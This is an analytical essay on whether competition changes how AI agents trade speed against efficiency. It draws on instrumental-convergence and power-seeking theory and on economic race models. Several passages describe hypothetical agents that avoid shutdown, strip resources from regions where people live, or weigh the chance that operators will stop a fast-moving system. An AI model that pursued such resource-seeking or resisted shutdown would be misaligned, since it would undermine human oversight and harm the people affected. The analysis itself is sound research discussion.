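# Does removing competition change how an AI agent trades speed against efficiency?

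## The question, and two reasons to hurry

An agent that gathers resources, whether a mining company or an AI system, often has to choose between getting them sooner and using up less to get them. People tend to attribute haste to competition, which suggests that an agent with no competitors would slow down and use less. Economists have long studied this problem in fisheries and patent races. It has come up again in research on advanced AI, where some expect a single system to end up with no serious competitors and others expect many systems competing for the same matter and energy.

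Suppose an AI agent has found a deposit that holds 100 units of energy. It can dig the deposit out in one year using 40 units, or in ten years using 5. The fast method leaves it with 60 units and the slow one with 95. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the energy only comes out when the digging ends.) An agent that is alone and can wait should choose the slow method.

Now suppose a second agent is heading for the same deposit. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but if it arrives before the digging ends, it takes everything. A plan that yields 95 units in year ten is worth little if the second agent will probably arrive in year four. The first agent may well do better to dig fast and burn the extra 35 units, even though its goals haven't changed.

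But an impatient agent would also dig fast, even when alone. It would look the same as an agent racing a competitor. Removing the competitor would slow only the agent that was racing.

### Omohundro's two reasons

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that rational systems will prefer to acquire resources quickly, both because they can then use them for longer and because the first to arrive can keep others from using them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It needs computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors, so it wants to get more of both soon.

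If the robot is alone, the second reason disappears because there is nobody to keep out. The first remains, because a computer bought this year can play a year more chess than one bought next year. Omohundro does not discuss how the strength of this reason depends on the resource. Land and computers yield something for every year the robot owns them, but fuel that can be burned only once yields the same whenever the robot burns it. Having the fuel early therefore helps only if the robot can invest the proceeds or prefers its results sooner.

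Omohundro described a drive toward efficiency alongside the drive to acquire. The same system will try to get as much as it can from every joule and every atom. Improving efficiency takes resources once and saves them for the rest of the system's life, so the system has a reason to improve early. That is a reason to design the drill quickly, but it doesn't settle how fast to drill.

Omohundro (2007), in a talk at the Singularity Summit, listed four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He expected self-improving systems to use as little free energy as they could, and noted that a reversible computation can in principle run without increasing entropy. But a physical process generally loses less free energy the more slowly it runs, and the loss approaches zero only as the process becomes very slow. An agent in a hurry therefore uses more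 free energy to do the same work.

In the same talk, Omohundro gave a rule for such trade-offs, which he called the resource balance principle. For example, a body should shift space from the lungs to the heart until a little more of either would do equal good. By the same rule, an agent should slow down until saving another unit of energy is worth no more than the extra time it takes. The value of that time depends on the agent's goals and on who else is around.

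### What counts as waste

Waste here means the resources an agent spends beyond what a sole owner with the same goals would spend to get the same thing. A sole owner controls the resource and faces no rival for it. In the deposit case, the patient agent wastes 35 units by digging fast because of the newcomer.

The hurried digger isn't being irrational, because its 35 units give it a better chance at the deposit. They are a loss only compared with the case in which nobody else was coming. Omohundro used a separate word, "vulnerability", for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. His example was someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who drives in circles as a result.

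It also doesn't mean wasteful by human values. An agent that digs slowly, loses almost nothing and then spends all 95 units on the digits of pi wastes nothing in this sense, though most people would say it had wasted all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point about technology in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers whose skills they made obsolete may still have had good reason to oppose them. Costs and benefits have to be measured by a specified agent's values. Removing a rival might save the 35 units, but it wouldn't give the agent a better use for the other 60.

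### What a lone agent would still want

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a terminal goal, as energy helps the chess robot win games. Resources are nearly always instrumental goals, so we can guess at an agent's interest in them without knowing its terminal goals.

Bostrom turned the guess into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro (2007) had called such tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives*, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked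 the word because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no such urge to file a tax return even though filing one serves most people's goals.

Bostrom also thought it entirely unwarranted to assume that a superintelligence with no competitive social world would stop at a modest level of wealth, even though people pile up wealth partly for status, friends and influence. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and a one-time use of resources to build a self-copying space probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

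The lone agent in this argument is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could each be one. A sole owner need not be a singleton, since it only has to control the one deposit.

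Bostrom's argument is mainly about how much a lone agent would take, and says much less about how fast it would do so or how much would be lost along the way. Two of his notes are more relevant to pace. In one, he points out that some present reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton, and that a singleton with a very high discount rate might not bother to develop some technologies at all. In the other, he considers an agent that cares less about gains the later they come, and finds that it need never stop expanding, because delay reduces the present value of the resources used to send the next probe by the same factor as the present value of what the probe brings back.

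Thorstad (2026) criticises the thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes between whether something would help with many goals, whether agents will pursue it, and how far they will go to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. His objection is strongest against predictions of catastrophe, which are his target. The deposit case requires only an agent that wants the energy. But the objection also applies to pace, because the usefulness of speed does not show that an agent will pursue it no matter how much efficiency it loses.

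Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He proves that it is one in certain precise senses, while noting that earlier formal results depend on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and situation. He also finds that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and less in a world of many powerful agents, where grabbing for power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want. If he is right, it is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when it is nearly unopposed than when it is one competitor among many, but that doesn't tell us how fast it would act.

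### Patience and hazard

Economists express impatience as a discount rate. At a discount rate r, a result worth 1 today is worth e^(−rt) if it comes t years from now. AI researchers more often use a discount factor, the share of value that remains after one period's delay. A result ten years off keeps about 90% of its value at a factor of 0.99 a year, and about 60% at 0.95.

A patient agent may still harm others. Thorstad quotes a conjecture by Alexander Turner and colleagues that very patient agents, those with a discount factor close to 1, will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. He thinks they gave little argument for it, but being patient doesn't rule out such behavior.

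Modeling the newcomer in the deposit case requires a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out the standard mathematics. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that the event has not happened after t years is e^(−ht).

This has the same form as the discounting formula. The value of a plan that pays off in year t, provided no rival comes first, is multiplied by e^(−rt) for impatience and by e^(−ht) for the risk of arrival, or e^(−(r+h)t) in total. A rival who might come at any time therefore affects the agent's choice just as extra impatience would, and nobody can tell the two apart by watching the agent dig. Other risks, such as the mine flooding or someone switching the agent off, add to r + h in the same way, and they remain when the rivals have gone.

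All this assumes that the agent knows the hazard rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that uncertainty about the rate changes the shape of the curve. If the agent thinks the rate is probably low but might be high, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that no rival has come by year t is 1/(1 + kt). This falls more slowly than the exponential curve for a known rate of k. The agent's estimate of the danger also falls as time passes without a rival, which gives it some reason to hurry less. If the estimate starts at 10% a year, it falls to 5% after ten years without a rival.

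### Four cases

The relevant comparison is therefore between patient and impatient goals, each with and without a rival. The table shows the present value of each of the two methods for the deposit, in units of energy. The discount rate is 1% or 8% a year, and the rival's hazard rate is zero or 10% a year.

| | No rival | Rival may arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient goals | Slow 86, fast 59: digs slowly | Slow 32, fast 54: digs fast and wastes 35 units |
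| Impatient goals | Slow 43, fast 55: digs fast | Slow 16, fast 50: digs fast and wastes nothing |

The two methods tie when the discount rate and the hazard rate add up to about 5.1% a year. Removing the rival moves an agent from the right-hand column to the left. This saves 35 units for the patient agent but none for the impatient one, because an impatient sole owner with the same goals would have spent the 40 units anyway.

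The example exaggerates the contrast by allowing only two speeds. An impatient agent that could choose any speed would probably dig somewhat faster under threat than alone, and so would waste something too. The example also leaves out whatever the rival uses up getting there.

### What it means to have no rivals

The simplest case is a rival that is already present. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, and that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed. In this model hurrying increases danger rather than wasting energy, but competition creates the same incentive to hurry.

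Agents are rivals only if they want different things, or if they want the same thing and one's gain leaves less for the rest. Tarsney imagines a case without rivalry, in which the members of a group ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it.

A potential rival has not arrived and may never arrive. An agent with no rivals on Earth can still belong in the right-hand column, because Bostrom would not call a world government a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Bostrom also conceded that when a superintelligence is unsure whether it has equals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

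Selection can favor speed whatever the agents expect. If a hundred agents with different discount rates share a field of deposits, the ones that dig fast will reach more of them. If those agents can use the energy to copy themselves, there will soon be more of them. The population then moves into the bottom row of the table without any agent changing its mind, and removing the rivals afterwards will not move it back. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could deliberately reshape such pressures, though it would have to do so before they had determined its own goals.

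Omohundro described a habit of this kind in a male bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a competitor. It flew at the bumper for hours, then came back every day for a month. Evolution had shaped the bird to drive off rivals but had not prepared it for shiny bumpers. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that a self-improving AI would do better, because it would look for all its possible weaknesses, not only those that competitors were already exploiting. But he meant weaknesses as judged by the system's own values, so a system that wants results soon for their own sake has no reason to consider its haste a weakness.

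## How an agent with no rivals chooses its pace

The agent at the deposit had only two speeds. A small model shows which speed a lone agent would choose if it could pick any, and how much its patience affects that choice.

Suppose the agent receives a prize V for completing a project. It chooses the completion rate h, a hazard rate like the one for the rival's arrival, but it can't fix the completion date. At h = 2 the project takes half a year on average, and at h = 0.5 it takes two years. The agent pays h² at the start, so doubling the pace quadruples the cost.

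Averaged over all possible completion dates, the discounted prize is worth V·h/(h + r). Discounting works like a second clock that wipes out the prize at rate r, and h/(h + r) is the chance that the project finishes first. The agent therefore maximises

V·h/(h + r) − h²

An agent with no rivals should speed up until a little more speed adds as much to the cost as to the present value of the prize, which happens when Vr/(h + r)² = 2h. With a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the best pace is about 1.64 and costs 2.7. At a discount rate of 1%, it falls to about 0.79 and costs 0.6, and the average wait roughly doubles, from seven months to fifteen.

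The best pace falls toward zero as the discount rate does. When the discount rate is exactly zero, there is no best pace, because the prize is worth 100 whenever it comes and going slower always saves something. An agent with a zero discount rate would therefore keep putting the project off.

When the discount rate r is small, the best pace is close to the cube root of Vr/2, where V is the size of the prize, so the prize matters as much as the discount rate. A patient agent with a discount rate of 1% and a prize of 1,000 chooses a pace of 1.70, slightly faster than an impatient agent with a rate of 10% and a prize of 100. None of this spending counts as waste, because the agent is already a sole owner.

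### One payment or a yearly yield

So far the prize has been a one-time gain, such as fuel that the agent burns once. Suppose instead that the project builds a machine that yields 10 units a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, the machine is worth 100 on completion, so nothing changes, but at 1% it is worth 1,000.

| Discount rate | One payment of 100 | 10 a year from completion |
|---|---|---|
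| 10% | Pace 1.64, cost 2.7 | Pace 1.64, cost 2.7 |
| 1% | Pace 0.79, cost 0.6 | Pace 1.70, cost 2.9 |
| 0.1% | Pace 0.37, cost 0.1 | Pace 1.71, cost 2.9 |

Patience slows the agent in the middle column but not in the last one. The machine's owner loses a year's output for each year of delay, and a patient owner minds that loss at least as much as an impatient one. The same is true of Omohundro's chess robot and its computers. A patient AI system should therefore not be expected to be slow about everything.

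### Why speed costs more

The h² in the model is an assumption, but *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives a reason to expect costs of roughly this shape. The argument applies to research problems with many possible approaches, each of which will probably fail. Thomas Edison, for example, is said to have tried 1,600 filament materials for his lamp. Trying every approach at once saves time, but it means paying for trials that an early success would have made unnecessary.

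Take ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success and a cost of one unit. Together they have an 89% chance of solving the problem. Scherer's formulas give these averages:

- One at a time: 4.5 units and 4.5 periods.
- Two batches of five: 6.6 units and 1.3 periods.
- All at once: 10 units and one period.

Moving from single trials to two batches saves about three periods for 2.2 units. Saving the last third of a period costs another 3.4.

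The agent in this model has no rival. It hurries because the benefits start when the research succeeds and end at a fixed time, so a delay means fewer periods of benefits. Scherer simulated projects with 25 periods of benefits and found that the larger the benefits per period, the more approaches are worth running in parallel.

He also found that rushing raises costs most when the agent wants a high chance of success. For a 99% chance of solving the problem, running all the trials at once cost about 4.3 times as much as spreading them over 25 periods. For a 50% chance, it cost only 1.4 times as much. An agent that wants near-certainty and has the time can therefore save a lot by waiting for each result.

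Learning from earlier trials makes waiting even more attractive. But teams working at the same time can share ideas and equipment, so the slowest schedule may cost more than a moderately slow one. Scherer doubted that this would make slower schedules more expensive in general, though he admitted there was little evidence. Parallel trials also tend to produce several successes, which helps an agent that wants the best solution rather than the first adequate one.

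### Reasons to hurry that need no rival

Risk, as well as impatience, can make a lone agent hurry. The risk of a flood or a shutdown adds to r, as it did at the deposit. An agent with a discount rate of 1% and a 9% yearly risk of losing the project behaves just like one with a discount rate of 10% and no such risk. It spends more than four times as much on speed as it would without that risk.

This holds only if the prize is safe once the agent finishes. If the same flood could destroy the machine after completion, the machine is worth less and the best pace falls slightly, from 1.70 to 1.64. The agent may also be able to build a flood wall with fewer resources than hurrying would take. And if hurrying creates the danger, perhaps because the agent's operators are more likely to stop a system that moves fast, the agent has a reason to slow down.

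Like danger, decay is a reason for an agent to use a higher discount rate. If a reservoir leaks 5% of its contents each year, an agent that wants the water should add 5 percentage points to its discount rate.

Growth similarly makes agents hurry even when they seem to have plenty of time. Suppose an agent cares only about its total wealth at some distant date and can reinvest that wealth at 10% a year until then. A prize that arrives a year late adds about 10% less to the final total. The agent therefore hurries as much as if it had a 10% discount rate, although it doesn't value early results for their own sake.

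An agent with a deadline wants the project finished by year D but doesn't care how early. At pace h, its chance of finishing in time is 1 − e^(−hD). For a prize of 100 and no discounting, the best pace is 0.66 with a ten-year deadline, at a cost of 0.4. With a one-year deadline, the best pace is 2.86, at a cost of 8.2, which is three times what the impatient agent spent.

Finally, speed may be part of the goal. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system gives every living person tumors because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. The request alone makes the system hurry, so removing competitors would not slow it down.

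Thorstad doubts that a capable system would read the instruction so crudely. He put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which answered that it would not infect anyone. A chatbot's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real laboratories. But he also cites an agent that was trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it cut down the forest.

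A highly intelligent agent could still be impatient if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is a hedonist, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. The hedonist would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom's point is that such a person could still be excellent at planning.

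### Reasons to go slowly

An agent whose goal doesn't depend on timing has no built-in reason to hurry, though danger, decay or growth may still give it one. The digits of pi will be the same next century, so whether an agent that wants to compute them should start now depends on whether it wants digits soon or as many as possible in the end.

A goal that the agent can fully satisfy limits how much it needs. If it wants 60 units of energy and already has them, it has no reason to dig for more at any speed, though it may have hurried to get the first 60. An agent that settles for a good enough result, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 under the name "satisficing", could still build a second agent that hurries. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) point out in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that one sure way to get a good enough result is to build another powerful agent that does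 not settle.

An agent's best pace also depends on how much it saves by going slowly, as with Omohundro's free energy. If speed takes ten times as many resources in the model, so that a pace of h uses 10h² instead of h², the impatient agent's best pace falls from 1.64 to 0.73. Its resource use still rises from 2.7 to 5.3, so a lower pace doesn't show that an agent is using less when the technology has changed.

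### Taking everything without hurrying

These considerations all concern pace, but the best-known formal work on lone AI agents is about what they would take. In an unusually clear example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether a powerful agent would leave alone a part of the world it didn't care about, such as the part where people live.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and adds these values up. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that needs some resources at first but later returns them with something extra, as solar panels can generate more energy than it took to make them.

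They prove three theorems about when an agent extracts resources from a region. If the agent is indifferent to the region and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then some best plan extracts resources from it. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts them. The third theorem extends this result to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, if its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

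In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions have enough 0s to flip, it burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. It leaves at most one 0 in the regions it cares about.

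The agent does all this without a rival. It also has no reason to hurry, because only the final state counts. A plan that strips the region in a thousand steps is no better than one that takes a million and ends in the same state. If the model included a choice between fast, wasteful burning and slow, efficient burning, the agent would choose the slower one whenever the energy saved could produce another 1.

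*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model as having an agent that adds up value over all the steps, whereas the original counts only the value at the end. Under Thorstad's description, a bit that became a 1 one step earlier would count for one more step, so the agent would want its 1s early even with no rivals.

His main objections don't depend on this. He finds the first two theorems unsurprising, comparing the agent's indifference to people with his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds. The third shows that an agent will make trade-offs between regions, as most decision-makers do and often should, but not that the trade-offs will be catastrophic. The designers of the Bit Universe agent could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into that region.

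I think the objection refutes the claim that every powerful agent will strip the Earth, but not the conditional result that an agent indifferent to a region will take what it can use there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that richer resources elsewhere would not protect the region, since the agent can take both. They estimate that a square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight per day and holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. By these figures, burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent could easily wait ten days, but the biosphere's energy would still be of some use to it.

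The paper acknowledges other limits of its model. In the model, the agent can find the best plan however hard the problem is, and it is separate from the world it acts on. Other agents appear only through effects the agent can already predict, so the model cannot show how it would respond to an equal.

### What far-sighted agents want

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions would be best for most goals. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined a state's power as the reward a perfect planner could collect from there, averaged over many possible goals. The definition leaves out the reward for the current state and rescales the rest to allow for the discount factor.

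In the main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down forever. Each room has two places worth visiting. On the right the agent can stay in either, but on the left it can stay in only one and has to keep leaving the other. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the right-hand room 2/3. The power of the left-hand room depends on the discount factor. It is 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step, and falls to 7/12 for one that cares about the distant future as much as the present.

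An agent's far-sightedness therefore affects what is worth having. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted agents long-term power. Writing on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, Turner explained that by far-sightedness he meant the agent's discount factor, not how many steps ahead it can plan.

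Some of the theorems, which hold at every discount factor, show that keeping more options open is best for most goals. Here "most" means that if any goal's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, the action that keeps more options open is best for at least as many of the resulting goals as the alternative is. But these theorems apply only when the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, which is rare outside toy examples.

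The more widely applicable theorems assume an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because it leaves them in one state forever and most goals rank some other state higher. In Pac-Man, most goals favor avoiding the ghosts, even goals unrelated to the usual score. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents accumulate resources at others' expense.

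An agent of this kind ignores anything temporary. It would accept any finite delay to reach a slightly better permanent position, so it would not hurry if doing so destroyed resources it could never replace. But it would also ignore any one-off loss that left its long-run reward unchanged. The theorems therefore describe its final position much better than its pace.

The option with more power isn't always best for most goals, either. Turner and colleagues built an example in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With random rewards, the second route is best two times out of three. The first has the higher average because it does much better for a minority of goals.

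Turner and colleagues caution that their results apply to perfect planners that can see the whole state of a finite world and do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to many agents that do not plan perfectly.

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions about an agent by counting possible goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible goal, but not one he was ever likely to have. Adding blackmail and murder to the acts he assigns values to multiplies the possible bad goals without making him any more dangerous. Likewise, we can learn little about a particular agent by counting the goals that favor avoiding shutdown until we know how it got its goals.

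He also invents Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the two rooms, so by the theorem most goals should favor going there. We could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as the same thing, but then we are making assumptions about what the agent values, not just counting states. That seems right to me, and it also applies to pace, because we can't learn an agent's discount rate by counting possible goals.

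Tarsney avoids some of these assumptions by giving his agents preferences over final outcomes instead of rewards at each step. He proves that an agent with almost any goal will take some risk to gain power, if the extra power would widen its choices in every direction and the risk is small enough. The largest risk it would take depends on its goals. Time matters only if the outcomes include dates, so the theorem assigns no value to speed.

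### How much and how fast

A lower discount rate slows the agent down in the one-payment model and, in Turner and colleagues' conjecture, makes it accumulate more. Patience can therefore make an agent act more slowly and take more, so a slow agent may still intend to take everything.

Removing a rival can change an agent's pace without changing how much it tries to take. If a potential rival has a 9% chance of arriving each year and the agent's own discount rate is 1%, removing the rival lowers the agent's best pace from 1.64 to 0.79, but the agent still wants the whole prize. A rival that speeds up in response requires a different model, in which each side's pace depends on the other's. The Bit Universe agent burned the region even though it never had a rival.

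The amount an agent digs up can change when its goal has a limit. Suppose the agent at the deposit wants exactly 95 units of energy and has several identical deposits within reach. It can get all 95 from one deposit by digging slowly, but if it digs fast, it keeps only 60 units from each and has to open a second. Without a rival, a patient agent would leave the second deposit in the ground, while an agent that wanted as much energy as possible would dig up both.

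## What races for a prize do to speed and cost

When a second agent starts work on the same project and whoever finishes first takes the whole prize, each agent has to choose its pace with the other's in mind. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) studies this as a patent race. Several firms each pay for their research at the start, each finishes at a random time, and only the first to finish gets anything.

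This adds a single term to the lone-agent model. If a is the combined completion rate of all the rivals, the agent maximizes

V·h/(h + r + a) − h²

where V is still the prize, h the agent's pace and r its discount rate.

As at the deposit, the two rates a and r appear only as a sum, so a rival acts exactly like extra impatience.

Raising r or a speeds the agent up only to a point. With a prize of 100, the best pace rises until it equals r + a, at about 3.54, and then falls. When r + a reaches 20, the best pace has fallen to about 2.06, because the prize will probably be gone before the agent finishes. Loury proved more generally that extra rivalry raises an agent's effort only while its own pace exceeds r + a, and that stronger rivalry than that lowers it.

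### One owner or two rivals

When two identical agents race for a prize of 100 with a discount rate of 10%, each agent's best pace depends on the other's. Each pace is the best response to the other only when both are about 3.54, and each agent then spends 12.5 units.

Now give both projects to one owner, who collects the same prize whichever finishes first. The owner runs each project at a pace of about 1.04. (It keeps both going because two slow projects cost less than one fast one.)

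| | Pace of each project | Total cost | Average wait | Value left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 1.04 | 2.2 | 5.7 months | 93 |
| Two rivals | 3.54 | 25 | 1.7 months | 74 |

The race brings the prize about four months sooner. This raises the prize's present value by 3 units but adds 23 units of cost, all of which is waste by the definition used here.

When an agent speeds up, the prize arrives a little earlier and the agent is more likely to win it. The owner of both projects benefits only from the earlier arrival, since it gets the prize whichever project wins. If the rival would have finished next week, finishing today is worth 100 units to the agent that does it but almost nothing to the two agents combined.

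Rivals and impatience can have the same effect on pace and spending, but they differ in what a late prize is worth. A lone agent with a discount rate of 364% would also choose a pace of 3.54 and spend 12.5 units, but a late prize would be worth little to it, whereas in a race somebody still gets the late prize.

Patience makes almost no difference to racing agents. At a discount rate of 1%, the two rivals still choose a speed of 3.54 each and spend 25 units, while an owner of both projects slows to about 0.50 and spends 0.5, so patient agents stand to gain the most when a race ends.

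Patience can even make the race worse, because Loury's prize is a perpetual flow of income, which is worth more at a lower discount rate. The lone agent's machine was the same kind of prize, worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 1%. At that rate, two rivals for the machine each choose a pace of about 11.2 and together spend 250 units, while one owner of both projects would spend about 2.3 in total.

### More rivals, and costs that stop

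With three or more firms, each of Loury's firms works more slowly than it would with two, although the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, found that the slowing depends on when the firms pay. In their version a firm pays a fixed sum to enter and then a running cost until somebody wins. Without the entry fee, and with a yearly cost of h², the payoff is

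(V·h − h²)/(h + r + a)

The rates a and r still enter only as a sum, but each firm now works faster as rivals are added. A firm stops paying as soon as any firm succeeds, so more rivals shorten the time it has to pay for a fast pace. In Loury's version, the firm spends the money at the start, and more rivals only lower its chance of recovering it.

The table uses the same prize and discount rate as before, with one project per firm. The running costs are averages in present value.

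| Firms | Pace of each, paid at the start | Total cost | Pace of each, paid while working | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 2.7 | 3.06 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 25 | 33.4 | 33 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 33 | 40.0 | 40 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 45 | 47.4 | 47 |

Cutting the number of firms from ten to two saves 20 units in Loury's version and 14 in the other. Going from two firms to one saves another 22 and 30 units, respectively. Most of the savings therefore come from removing the last rival, so a policy that only reduces the number of rivals may save less than expected.

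In both versions, for a given number of firms, each one spends more than would be best for the group. Too many firms may also enter, because a newcomer ignores what its entry costs the others. Suppose that firms pay at the start and that entering costs another 5 units. At most ten firms can then enter without expecting a loss, and together they spend about 95 units on a prize worth 100.

### Contests in which speed is worth nothing

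In the 1980s economists developed a simpler model that leaves out time. Gordon Tullock had proposed it for rent-seeking, such as lobbying for a government favor. If contestant i spends x_i, its chance of winning is x_i^m divided by the sum of the same expression for all contestants. The exponent m determines how strongly spending affects the odds. At m = 0 all contestants are equally likely to win, whatever they spend, and at m = 1 a contestant that spends twice as much as another is twice as likely to win.

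With n identical contestants, each spends

m(n − 1)V/n²

For a prize of 100 and m = 1, two contestants spend 25 each, for a total of 50, and ten contestants spend 9 each, for a total of 90. A lone contestant would win with a token payment, so practically all of this spending is waste.

Loury's race becomes such a contest when the discount rate is zero. Each firm's chance of winning is then its share of the total pace, and because a pace of h costs h², its pace is the square root of its spending. This is Tullock's formula with m = 1/2. It gives totals of 25 for two firms and 45 for ten, almost the same as the figures in Loury's half of the table. Baye and Hoppe (2003) set out the connection in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

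Economists call the loss rent dissipation, the total cost of a contest relative to the prize. Early writers on rent-seeking assumed that contestants would use up the whole prize. Under Tullock's formula, two contestants do so only when m = 2. At higher values, they would lose money on average by following the formula, so it no longer applies. In *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, Dickson and colleagues (2022) describe the Tullock paradox, the puzzle that contestants spend far less than the prize is worth.

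The formula assumes that contestants judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) considers players who overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. A little overconfidence, relative to the number of players, makes them put in more effort, and their total effort can exceed the value of the prize. A lot of overconfidence makes them put in less, presumably because they think a small effort will be enough. More overconfidence always draws in more entrants.

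### Taking a prize before it is ripe

Haste can also mean starting too early. The economist Yoram Barzel showed in 1968 that a race to innovate can destroy the whole value of the innovation. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) applied Barzel's argument to land.

In Haddock's example, farmers in the East are considering an empty plot in the West. The resources needed to farm it earn 200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn 200 in year t, and 10 more in each year after that. A sole owner would leave the plot empty until year t.

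If the plot belongs to whoever settles it first, a farmer who waits until year t arrives too late. A farmer who moves in year t − 1 loses 10 that year but gets all the later gains. Someone else will then move in year t − 2, accepting a loss of 20 and then one of 10, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, a farmer settles the plot ten years early, when it earns only 100 a year. The early losses then exactly cancel the later gains, so the land yields no net gain.

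Patience again makes matters worse. By the same calculation, at a discount rate of 5%, a farmer settles the plot twenty years early, when it earns nothing, because a patient farmer values the distant gains more. An observer who saw the farmer on that unprofitable plot might well mistake this patience for impatience.

Haddock's remedy is to create an owner before the plot is worth using. A government can claim the land and sell it to speculators, who then have good reason to wait. Farmers may still compete by bidding, but their money goes to the seller, whereas harvests lost to early settlement benefit nobody. Haddock admits that this requires someone with the power to enforce the title, and that it doesn't work for things nobody can yet describe, such as most of the next decade's inventions.

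Fudenberg and Tirole reached a related result in 1985 for two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Each firm wants to adopt just before the other, so the date of the first adoption moves earlier until going first is no better than going second.

But a rival can also make an agent wait. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, studied two firms that might enter a growing market, where the innovator and the imitator face different costs. Depending on those costs, the firms either race to be first or hold back, hoping the other will go first. Holding back is more likely when demand is very uncertain. The industry is worth most when the firms do neither. Removing the rival would slow a firm that was racing and speed up one that was holding back.

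Reducing competition without removing it may also help. In a model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, weaker patent rights reduce competition and lead firms to patent later, which can raise welfare by as much as 46%.

### Agents that already have something to lose

The agents so far started with nothing, but an agent that already earns income from an older technology will lose that income when the new technology replaces it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist protected from all competition therefore gains less from an invention than a newcomer would. Economists call this the replacement effect.

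Suppose the monopolist's old technology is worth 60 units to it, and the new one is worth 100 but makes the old one obsolete, so the monopolist gains only 40 by finishing. At a 10% discount rate, its best pace is 1.19, compared with 1.64 for a lone agent that starts with nothing.

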